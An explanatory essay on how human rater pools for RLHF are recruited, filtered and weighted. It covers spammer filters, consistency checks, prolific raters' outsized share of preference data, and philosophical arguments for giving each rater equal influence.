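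Ali and colleagues showed that a group's feedback can change a model, but not that it produces a model the group prefers. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate the trained models' emotional awareness and didn't ask the groups to judge the models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. But conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants had, so they might also have rated the trained models differently from GPT-4o-mini. The prompts covered only one subject in two rich countries.

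Members of each group also disagreed a lot with one another. Agreement on toxicity ratings within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so recruiting one conservative, for example, is a poor way to learn what another thinks.

*Whose Preferences?* gives further reason to doubt that adding a group's members to the pool automatically benefits the group. The researchers showed 1,000 annotators, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, 20 pairs of similar online comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. For each pair, the annotators judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one comment. The researchers then combined these answers with older data and trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on labels from different groups of annotators.

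| Labels used for training | Accuracy in predicting white annotators | Accuracy in predicting non-white annotators |
|---|---|---|
| White annotators' | 66.5% | 58.4% |
| Non-white annotators' | 58.1% | 55.6% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on this measure. The classifier trained on white annotators' labels predicted non-white annotators' labels better than the classifier trained on their own group's labels did. The researchers suggest that differences in the amount of data and in disagreement within groups may contribute to this result. The experiment differs from RLHF in that it used small moderation classifiers, and its labels recorded what annotators thought the average American would say, not their own opinions.

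Recruitment can affect which questions people ask as well as how they judge the answers. In the Anthropic, Llama 2 and PRISM projects, the people who compared answers also wrote the prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that older people in PRISM asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and that Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. A pool without older people would provide fewer examples of the questions they ask. But only 11 percent of the links the researchers tested between personal characteristics and topics were statistically significant, and people of many backgrounds discussed every topic.

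Even a varied pool of raters can't express preferences that none of the available answers reflect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person struggling with a loss. Some people would like a chatbot to affirm their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. If every answer is secular, a religious rater can only choose the one she dislikes least.

Zhang and colleagues compared the YouGov participants' choices with the answers of 21 models. They placed both on two scales from research on world values, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both scales, but the models' English answers clustered towards the secular and self-expressive ends, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. When the researchers generated four answers to the same prompt in the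 usual way, often none of them was traditional.

When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers representing "diverse values", the share of sets containing traditional answers rose from 15 percent on average to 60 percent. They then trained models to favour each end of the two scales in turn. The training barely worked with the usual answers, but with the varied answers, the methods that changed the model itself produced models that beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. An AI judge replaced the raters in these training experiments, so they show what a pool's feedback could teach a model, not what a real pool would have chosen. Meta used the same technique to generate the answers for Community Alignment.

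## Who is kept and who is removed?

A rater's judgments may not reach the model. A developer or its vendor can stop giving her work, delete her past judgments, or both. Some checking is necessary because some raters are careless or even hostile. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. But many of the usual checks also catch honest people who are tired, slow or in a minority.

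### What the filters measure

A developer may remove a rater for a clear error, such as saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may also remove her for being inconsistent or for disagreeing with other raters, though neither is clearly a mistake. She is inconsistent if she prefers the longer of two answers on Monday and the shorter of the same two on Tuesday. She disagrees with other raters if she finds a joke harmless and eight out of ten of them find it offensive.

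*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) applies the word "proxies" to the entry requirements, trial tasks and later checks that clients use to identify good data and screen out bad workers. The word fits because clients can seldom observe how carefully a rater thinks and have to infer it from something easier to measure.

| Filter | What it can detect | Honest people who may also fail |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Poor reading, missing knowledge, ignoring the guidelines | People who disagree with the developer, if the "right" answers are matters of opinion |
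| Hidden question with a fixed answer | Factual errors, carelessness | People who notice a real ambiguity in the question |
| Attention check, such as an instruction to pick the second answer | Not reading | People who lapse once in a long session |
| Agreement rate | Random clicking, misunderstanding the task | People with minority opinions |
| Repeated question | Random clicking, lack of a settled opinion | People who are tired or have changed their minds |
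| Speed check | Clicking without reading, using AI | Experienced raters if the check penalises fast work, careful ones if it penalises slow work |
| Invitation to further work | Good work in the past | People whose good work nobody noticed |

Raters can get into trouble for working too fast or too slowly. According to Cox, reviewers on OpenAI projects treat very quick work as one sign that a contractor has used AI. Handshake AI, a company that supplies data workers, suspended contractors on OpenAI projects for reasons that included exceeding the benchmark time for a task, according to Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay*. Time limits can also cause the errors that other filters detect. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers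 in the AI Machine*. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Invitations are the hardest filter to challenge, because a worker who never gets one may not know that anyone assessed her. When Anthropic selected a group of crowdworkers in 2022, the others could carry on with the ordinary tasks. Platforms' records of how often clients accepted a worker's past tasks cause a similar problem, because one client's unfair rejection can prevent her from getting work with clients who have never seen what she did.

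### Selecting for agreement

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT's contractors measured how far they agreed with the company's researchers. The researchers first labeled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, where sensitive meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political content. Candidates labeled the same material, and the researchers measured how often the labels matched. Candidates also ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Finally, candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.

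The researchers aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on both the sensitivity labels and the rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively, but without seeing candidates' names.

Two candidates might each agree with the researchers on 70 of 100 comparisons but differ on the other 30 for different reasons. One hurried and misread long answers. The other read everything and marked down answers that she thought were flippant about religion. Both miss the cutoff with the same score, but a researcher could easily tell them apart by looking at which comparisons each got "wrong". Neither is suitable if raters are supposed to copy the developer's judgment, but the developer needs the second candidate if raters are supposed to show what a community thinks.

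### What happens when developers filter out spammers

Agreement is also a common basis for removing people after they have started work. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well agreement separates honest raters with unusual opinions from spammers, who answer without doing the task properly. They could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered, often because the others didn't record who the spammers were or no longer included their answers. The same gaps make it hard for an outsider to check whether a past removal was fair.

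In the first dataset, DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of 350 items on a three-point scale. The dataset's creators had labeled 19 of these raters as spammers. In the second, a survey, 207 Mechanical Turk workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork, and 40 of them were labeled as spammers. The labels came from manual checks and several kinds of evidence, including attention checks, so they are more reliable than a single filter but may still contain mistakes.

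Fleisig and colleagues compared three ways of scoring raters. Cohen's kappa measures how often two people agree beyond chance, and the researchers averaged it over each rater's pairings with everyone else. Raters also score higher on CrowdTruth when they agree with others, but disagreeing about an item that divides everybody lowers a rater's score less. MACE estimates the probability that each rater gives the true answer instead of following a spamming habit, so it assumes that each item has a true answer. For each method, the researchers removed progressively more of the lowest-scoring people and checked how many decisions to keep or remove someone were correct.

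Keeping everyone scores surprisingly well by this measure. It is right about every honest rater, which makes it 85 percent accurate for DICES-350 and 81 percent accurate for the survey. Removing a spammer adds one correct decision, and removing an honest rater takes one away. On the survey, no method ever did better than keeping everyone, so at least half of the people any method removed were not spammers.

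The results for DICES-350 were somewhat better. MACE and Cohen's kappa beat keeping everyone as long as they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters, and they did best when they removed 2 to 4 percent. That is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than keeping everyone.

Fleisig and colleagues don't separately report how often people with minority opinions were wrongly removed, but the remaining answers give evidence that some were. As the three methods removed more people, the answers to each item generally became less varied, especially under CrowdTruth, and the average answer eventually moved away from the average among honest raters. On the survey, this shift was small until about 5 percent of raters had been removed, so the researchers recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of raters based on their answers alone.

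These methods work poorly because they look for spammers who answer more randomly than honest raters. Most of the real spammers gave answers about as varied as those of honest raters, and the ones who stood out were less random because they kept giving the same answer. Repeating one answer can make a spammer look reliable. Suppose seven in ten raters call any given answer "safe", and their judgments are otherwise independent. A spammer who always says "safe" would agree with an honest rater 70% of the time, while two honest raters would agree with each other 58% of the time.

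| Rater | How often she says "safe" | Average agreement with another rater |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer who never reads | 100% | 70% |
| Typical honest rater | 70% | 58% |
| Strict honest rater | 40% | 46% |

A developer who required 50 percent agreement would remove the strict rater and keep the spammer. Fleisig and colleagues found a similar problem when they added artificial spammers to their data. Cohen's kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all handled spammers who clicked at random well. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth never did better than removing nobody. MACE caught all of these spammers in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers looked competent.

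Two datasets are a narrow basis for a general rule, and neither consists of comparisons between two answers. But agreement rates would cause the same problem with comparisons. Ben, whose unusual preference for long answers gave him so much influence in the earlier example, would be among the first people removed. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as time spent and responses to questions with unambiguous answers.

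### Is self-consistency a fairer standard?

A developer could instead check whether a rater's own answers are consistent. This check will usually catch someone who clicks at random, but a rater can pass it even if nobody shares her opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for such checks in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot.

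They found inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases seemed to reflect confusion about the task, and one a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases.

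A prompt's wording can also affect how people rate it. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points about 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

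To study the effect of filtering, however, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in a way that involved no repeated questions. They used AI models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her scores

The random sets contained as many scores as the theme. A ratio near 0 means she scored everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means her scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

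The measure can penalise people for drawing distinctions, because prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. Suppose a rater gives five privacy prompts 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, because some ask for public facts and others for a stranger's home address. The variance is 1,000. If random sets of five of her scores have the same variance on average, her ratio is 1, even though she might repeat every score exactly if asked again. A rater who gives all five prompts 90 gets a perfect ratio of 0.

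Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full gap in their abstract as the shift caused by filtering. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, so this filter would tend to remove the more permissive raters.

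The researchers also simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 reversals when only the more consistent half took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they do not show how either number relates to the percentage. The 11 reversals suggest that some verdicts were easily reversed whichever half the developer removed. The reversals do not show that the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

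This filter would not obviously single out a demographic group. Age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and politics explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. But a developer could remove raters evenly from every group and still remove mostly people who think fewer prompts are harmful. A rater removed this way could fairly object that a filter meant to check her reliability had in effect screened her for her opinions.

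A test that repeats identical questions avoids this problem, but honest people can still fail it. Tired raters make more mistakes late in a session, and someone reading in her second language may misunderstand a technical phrase in one version of a question but not in another. The PluriHarms analysis didn't include fatigue or fluency as possible explanations. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 percent of data workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and a rater without enough training may change her mind as she learns the job.

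People also reconsider their judgments. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of two texts and then explain how their backgrounds had shaped their judgments. One woman called a job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people with perfect fluency. A consistency check would count the revision against her, even though her second judgment was more thoughtful.

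Chance also affects who is removed, because developers can repeat only a few questions per rater. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20. Suppose 100 raters would each repeat their own judgment 80 percent of the time, and the developer removes anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 judgments. About nine of them would fail through bad luck. The developer would have treated equally reliable people differently, which violates the principle of individual fairness.

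Self-consistency is a fairer standard than agreement if the developer tests it with identical questions of similar difficulty and investigates poor results before anyone loses work. However, a person who always misreads the instructions in the same way will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters range gradually from good to bad, so any cutoff separates people who are almost alike. Discarding unstable answers or giving an inconsistent rater less weight would be less drastic than removing her.

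### What does a developer owe the people it removes?

No filter is accurate enough to make mistakes rare, so it matters how a developer or vendor removes raters. A rater can reasonably ask for the criteria in advance, the reason if she fails, a review of the decision, and pay for work she has done. The evidence about current practice comes mostly from workers, petitions and lawyers, and nobody has measured how common the abuses are.

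Cox describes a conflict between explaining suspicions and catching cheats. Contracts at Mercor, a company that hires raters for OpenAI projects, forbid the use of AI, and Mercor says it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used AI to complete a task. An internal document tells people who review other contractors' work to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. It also tells them not to explain why they suspect someone, since that would make cheating easier to hide. Signs of AI use include repetitive wording and certain punctuation habits, but some people naturally write that way.

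The secrecy has a sensible purpose, but it leaves a wrongly accused rater with no specific accusation to answer. A vendor could keep its list of warning signs private and still tell her which rule she allegedly broke and which pieces of work are in question. A second reviewer could then ask her to explain those judgments or do a few similar tasks under observation. This would give an honest rater a chance to clear herself while revealing little to cheats about how to avoid detection.

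Other platforms have faced complaints that they offer no such chance. The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* alleges that Outlier closed hundreds of accounts without warning, explanation or appeal and kept money the contractors had earned. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents AI data workers, says its clients could not challenge an automated system's decisions. Business Insider reported that Handshake AI suspended the accounts of five contractors on OpenAI projects without warning. Handshake gave reasons, including discrepancies in credentials and work done outside the United States, but also withheld thousands of dollars in payments.

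*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of app-based workers in India, proposes a more detailed standard. Under it, a removal notice should state the exact rule, show timestamped evidence, and include a button for starting an appeal on the same screen. Workers should be able to see when a decision is due, and they should get a warning and a temporary suspension before permanent removal. Most of this would suit raters too, though "low agreement" would be a poor reason to give unless the developer had told them that agreement was part of the job.

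Paying for a judgment and training on it are separate decisions. A rater who followed the instructions has done her job even if the developer later discards her work because few people agreed with her. Refusing to pay for faked tasks is easier to defend, but the faking doesn't justify withholding what the rater had already earned honestly. Screening can also take up people's time before they earn anything. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier workers in five countries said their training time was mostly unpaid.

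Appeals also help protect workers from being removed for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. One participant in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) recalled that a platform banned workers who had complained together about a pay cut. A developer training on the remaining workers' judgments could not tell from the data that anyone was missing, or why.

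## Do the most prolific raters dominate?

Raters who pass a developer's filters don't all contribute the same amount, and pooling their comparisons gives more weight to those who contribute more. Suppose 21 people compare two styles of answer, A and B. One of them, Carla, makes 80 comparisons and prefers A every time. The other 20 make one comparison each, and all prefer B. A reward model fitted to the pooled data predicts that a person will prefer A 80 percent of the time, although 20 of the 21 prefer B.

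If g is A's score minus B's, the loss is

loss(g) = 80 log(1 + exp(−g)) + 20 log(1 + exp(g))

This is smallest when g = ln(80/20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. At that gap, a comparison from one of the other 20 people pulls four times as hard as one of Carla's, because it contradicts the reward model's prediction. But Carla has made four times as many comparisons as the others combined, so the two sides balance. If each person counted once, the predicted probability of preferring A would be 1 in 21, or about 5 percent.

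Reinforcement learning can widen Carla's lead. In theory, training multiplies the model's odds of choosing A over B by exp(g/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If the model used both styles equally often at first and β is 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, so it uses style A 94 percent of the time.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper, avoids this problem by assuming that every annotator is equally likely to be given each comparison. Carla would then make about five of the 100 comparisons on average. But real projects often let annotators do as much work as they like.

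### How concentrated is the data?

The most detailed figures come from two Anthropic projects from 2022. One was a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a model behave badly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 50 of some 300 crowdworkers made about 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks. The busiest 50 averaged about 620 attacks each, and the others about 30.

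These workers also acted as raters. At each turn of a conversation, they chose the more harmful of two answers, using their own idea of harm. Anthropic trained a reward model for harmlessness on these choices, but only those from 17,739 attacks on one model. The 80 percent figure covers all the attacks, so the busiest workers' share of the training data could have been higher or lower.

Anthropic's other project collected comparisons for its helpful and harmless assistant. When the company first assessed its workers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80 percent of the data. It then relied on a "select" group of about 30, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. Bai and colleagues report that the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons each week, so on average each of them supplied about four to six times as many as an Upwork worker.

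Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker had chosen the weakest strength of preference, and weighted the rest equally. A worker who expressed firm preferences therefore had more of her comparisons used than one who made just as many but was often undecided.

Contributions to volunteer projects can be uneven too. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks in 2023, an average of about 46 each, but Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. They thought this probably gave those users' values and interests too much weight, and called for research on the effect.

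Meta's Community Alignment, released in 2025, appears much less concentrated. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons per annotator, and their totals imply a mean of 65 comparisons. A few very prolific people would have pulled the mean far above the median, as in Carla's group, where the median is one comparison and the mean is almost five.

### How pay and access produce the skew

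Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour. Bai and colleagues say the Mechanical Turk workers produced more because they tended to opt in to more work and because their pay encouraged quicker conversations. Workers paid by the hour earn nothing extra by hurrying, but a worker paid by the task who halves her time on each comparison doubles both her hourly earnings and her share of the data.

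Free time also matters. Red-teamers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could then choose to do another set. Ganguli and colleagues found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, so 620 attacks would take about 62 hours at most. Someone with a full-time job and children might manage only a few sets, even if her judgment is excellent.

Developers can add to the skew by giving more work to people who have already done a lot. Anthropic assessed only its most prolific Mechanical Turk workers when it formed the select group, which then regularly received high-priority tasks. The other workers mostly got red-teaming tasks, and less regularly. Anthropic might never have read the conversations of a careful worker who started late or worked slowly.

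OpenAssistant used points and leaderboards to encourage its unpaid volunteers to contribute more. Many of the points depended on how other volunteers rated a contribution, so the system also rewarded quality. Kilcher and colleagues considered giving people with more points first choice of the more engaging tasks, which could have further widened the gap between the most prolific contributors and everyone else.

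These projects differed in their tasks, platforms and recruitment, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pay. Community Alignment paid by the hour, which may help explain why its work was spread more evenly among raters. Assigning each person a fixed amount of work has a more predictable effect. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations, and the median was six.

### Why a large share may have little effect

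A rater who supplies most of the data may still have little influence on the model. Suppose Carla's preference depends on the question, and she chooses A in 64 of her 80 comparisons. The other 20 people choose A in 16 of their 20 comparisons. The pooled prediction for A is 80 percent with or without Carla's data. In the original example, she also supplies 80 percent of the data, but removing her would leave only comparisons that favour B, so her data changes which style gets the higher score.

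Carla's influence also depends on whether anyone else judges the same answers. Suppose the developer shows each of her 80 pairs to two of the people who prefer B, and keeps only the majority's choice. Carla is then outvoted two to one every time. OpenAssistant similarly used a voting method to combine several volunteers' rankings of the same replies. A power user could rank more sets of replies than other people, but other volunteers ranked each set too.

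According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's preference data had only one annotator per prompt. The reward model could still learn from other people's judgments of similar answers, but those are weaker evidence when the topic is unusual. Bai and colleagues discouraged workers from repeating themselves and suspected that experienced workers moved towards more esoteric conversations. A few busy workers may therefore have supplied nearly all the evidence on those topics.

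### Can a model learn its busiest annotators?

Some evidence that models pick up the habits of individual annotators predates RLHF for chatbots. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences. OpenBookQA contains questions about science, and CommonsenseQA about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The five most prolific crowdworkers on each dataset wrote about half of OpenBookQA and 70 percent of CommonsenseQA, but only 22 percent of MNLI.

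The researchers trained BERT-base, a small language model of the time, on each dataset and ran three main experiments.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the annotator's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the annotator's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Success at recognising prolific authors (1 is perfect) | 0.8 for the busiest | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
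| Change in accuracy on authors absent from training, in percentage points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

In the first experiment, the researchers labeled each example with its author. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance. They then trained the model to tell from the text alone which of the five most prolific authors had written an example, or whether it was someone else. The model did this well on the two smaller datasets and poorly on MNLI.

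The third experiment tested the model on new authors. The researchers removed all the examples by five occasional authors from the training data, then compared the model's accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. They did this for five groups of authors in each dataset. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for every group, by up to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others.

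These falls may have occurred because some authors wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues trained the model without one prolific author's examples, then moved 10 to 30 percent of that author's examples into the training data, removing others to keep its size constant. If the questions were merely hard, training on a few of them should have made little difference. But accuracy on the author's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five top authors in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

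The change was marginal on MNLI, the largest dataset. Geva and colleagues suggest that its size and more even distribution of work made the model less sensitive to individual authors. Identity still helped slightly, by 1.6 points, a gain very unlikely to be chance with so many examples.

These annotators wrote text rather than comparing answers, which limits what the results imply for RLHF. Someone who writes hundreds of questions may have verbal habits that give away the right answer. A rater usually chooses between answers that a model wrote, so her choices contain less of her own language. Her choices can still reveal a consistent preference, such as for long answers. In projects where raters also write the prompts, a model can learn from their wording too. Geva and colleagues did not test whether a reward model adopts its busiest raters' preferences.

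Their findings do show that a developer could miss the problem by testing a reward model on comparisons held back at random, because the prolific raters dominate the test as well as the training. In the first example, a reward model that always favours A would match about 80 percent of the held-back comparisons but the preference of only one of the 21 people. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and testing. A developer could also report how well the reward model predicts each person's choices and average those results, so that Carla counts no more than anyone else.

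### Evidence that volume matters less

Two studies from 2026 give some reason to doubt that prolific raters distort results. In a study of inconsistent ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether a few people who supplied several cases had skewed the averages. For their 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM, they used two methods to calculate the average gap between a person's scores.

| Type of inconsistency | Average gap, counting each case equally | Average gap, counting each person equally |
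|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion about the task | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All 44 cases | 34.96 | 33.17 |

Counting people equally changed every category by less than a point but lowered the overall average by 1.8 points, which means people with more cases tended to have larger gaps. The check is reassuring about this measure of inconsistency, but it involved no model training and didn't cover which answers people preferred. Prolific raters are also unlikely to dominate PRISM, since its participants were all asked for the same number of conversations.

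In a second, much larger study, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms predict how a particular person will rate a text, for example for hatefulness or politeness. The researchers asked whose ratings the algorithms predicted badly, and expected larger errors for people who disagreed with others and for people who had supplied fewer ratings.

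The results supported only the first expectation. When a person's disagreement with others was one standard deviation higher, the prediction error rose by 0.025, on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. When the share of texts a person had left unrated was one standard deviation higher, the error rose by 0.001, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.003. The second effect was not statistically significant, and even the upper end of its confidence interval is about an eighth of the first effect. For these algorithms, having unusual opinions was a bigger disadvantage than having rated few texts.

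But the algorithms were designed to make predictions for individuals, whereas a pooled reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. An algorithm that tracks which ratings are Carla's can predict that she likes A without predicting that everybody does. The study therefore doesn't show whether pooling would favour her. It was also correlational, since the researchers didn't remove some of a person's ratings to see whether predictions for that person got worse. People who rate many texts may differ from those who rate few in ways that hide an effect.

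### When volume becomes dominance

Prolific raters dominate when their preferences differ from other raters' and few other people judge the same or similar items. If their preferences match everyone else's, their extra comparisons make the reward model's rankings more certain but don't change them. If many other people judge the same items, their judgments can offset a prolific rater's. Dominance matters most when raters are meant to show what a community thinks or to decide for it, and least when they are meant to copy the developer's judgment.

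Some evidence suggests that busy raters differ from others in background. Anthropic surveyed its select workers and its general pool in 2022. Only 11 percent of the select workers were 45 or older, compared with 39 percent of the general pool, and 18 percent had no degree, compared with 35 percent. Only 28 select workers answered. The company had also chosen them partly for their writing, so volume alone doesn't explain the gap. Differences in age and education also don't prove that the two groups preferred different answers.

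Doing a lot of rating may change people's preferences, a possibility Lambert lists among the open questions about RLHF. Anthropic's select workers were in daily contact with its researchers, so their preferences could have moved closer to the researchers' over time. If so, the developer would have most influenced the raters who contributed the most data.

To show whether prolific raters dominate a particular model's feedback, a developer would have to release a record of each comparison, including those that filters removed, with one code for the rater and another for the pair of answers. Totals of raters and comparisons don't show how much each person contributed or who else judged the same items. Outsiders would also need a set of pairs that both prolific and occasional raters had judged, because otherwise a difference in preferences could come from the different questions each group saw.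 The developer could then refit the reward model without its busiest raters, or with each rater weighted equally, and publish how often the higher-scoring answer in a pair changed.

Public datasets seldom allow all of this. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's preference data doesn't identify who made each comparison. PRISM identifies its raters by code but has only one rater per prompt. Community Alignment has rater codes and 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers could run the test there, although its raters did fairly similar amounts of work. They can't run it on Anthropic's data, where the work was much more concentrated among a few raters.

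Releasing such data could reveal who the raters are. Geva and colleagues' model could recognise prolific authors from their writing, so replacing a rater's name with a code may not keep her anonymous if the dataset also contains prompts she wrote. A developer worried about this could give the full data to an independent auditor and publish only the results of refitting.

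## Should everyone have equal influence, or the most affected more?

Carla's 80 comparisons outweighed those of 20 other people because she had time to make them. That isn't a good reason to give her more say over how a model answers everyone. One remedy is to count each person equally, and another is to give the most say to the people with the most to gain or lose.

### The case for equal influence

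The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends equality by looking at how people stand towards one another. Suppose two people like a finished model's answers, but only one could have changed them. The other depends on that person's goodwill, even if it never fails. Kolodny calls an objection to this kind of relationship a "complaint against inferiority". In *Replies*, a response to critics of his book *The Pecking Order*, he discusses complaints about the "material and symbolic frameworks" that people share, and describes equal influence over those frameworks as a natural remedy. A chatbot that answers millions of people is arguably such a framework.

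Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), who criticise Thomas Christiano's view in *Democracy and Proportionality*, summarise it as holding that, on matters a group can only settle together, giving everyone's interests equal consideration means giving everyone equal power. Christiano also holds that equality must be public, so that people can see that others are treating them as equals. A developer's staff may sincerely try to weigh everyone's interests fairly, but outsiders can check whether each person got one vote more easily than they can check the staff's weighing, especially if they disagree with the staff about what those interests are. Marmor (2005), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, similarly argues that an authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of power.

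There is also a mathematical argument. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, even if it is a tie. It must treat the two options alike. One person's change of mind must be enough to break a tie. The rule must also be anonymous, so the result stays the same if any two people swap votes.

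Pooled training fails the anonymity condition when people contribute different amounts. If Carla swapped preferences with one of the other 20 people, the data would contain one comparison for style A and 99 for style B. The predicted probability of preferring A would fall from 80 percent to 1 percent, although the number of people on each side wouldn't change. But May's theorem doesn't show that a rule ought to be anonymous. Anyone who thinks the most affected people should count for more will reject anonymity, so the case for it rests on arguments like Kolodny's and Christiano's.

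### Equal in what respect?

*Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (Dworkin, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of political power. A person's impact is the difference she can make alone, by voting. Her influence, in Dworkin's sense, also includes the difference she can make by persuading others. A rater's influence on a reward model, measured by how the model changes when her feedback is removed, is closer to what Dworkin calls impact.

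Most raters work alone and have few chances to persuade one another, but the people who write their instructions can persuade all of them at once. In Dworkin's terms, a researcher who never judges an answer can therefore have a lot of influence but no impact.

Dworkin thinks equal impact is too modest a goal, because a person whose opinions the government censors still has one vote. But he also rejects equal influence. To keep influence equal, people would have to hold back good arguments for fear of convincing too many others, which he calls "a pointless minuet of deference". He thinks we can object to a billionaire's political influence because the wealth behind it is unjust, without holding that everyone should be equally persuasive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly accept influence through good reasons and reject influence through threats, bribes or manipulation. For feedback on AI models,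 this suggests equalising raters' impact and letting them persuade one another if they deliberate, while limiting pressure from staff who control their pay.

Equality among raters is not enough. Dworkin points out that the citizens of a dictatorship have equal power because none of them has any. A developer could count every rater equally and still make all the important decisions itself. Kolodny's complaint would then apply to the developer's power over everyone else.

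A developer that wants to equalise impact must also decide what to count. Suppose each of Carla's 80 comparisons was for a different prompt, while the other 20 people all judged the same pair of answers to another prompt.

| What has equal weight | Share of the weight for style A | Predicted probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Each person | 1 of 21 | 5% |
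| Each prompt | 80 of 81 | 99% |

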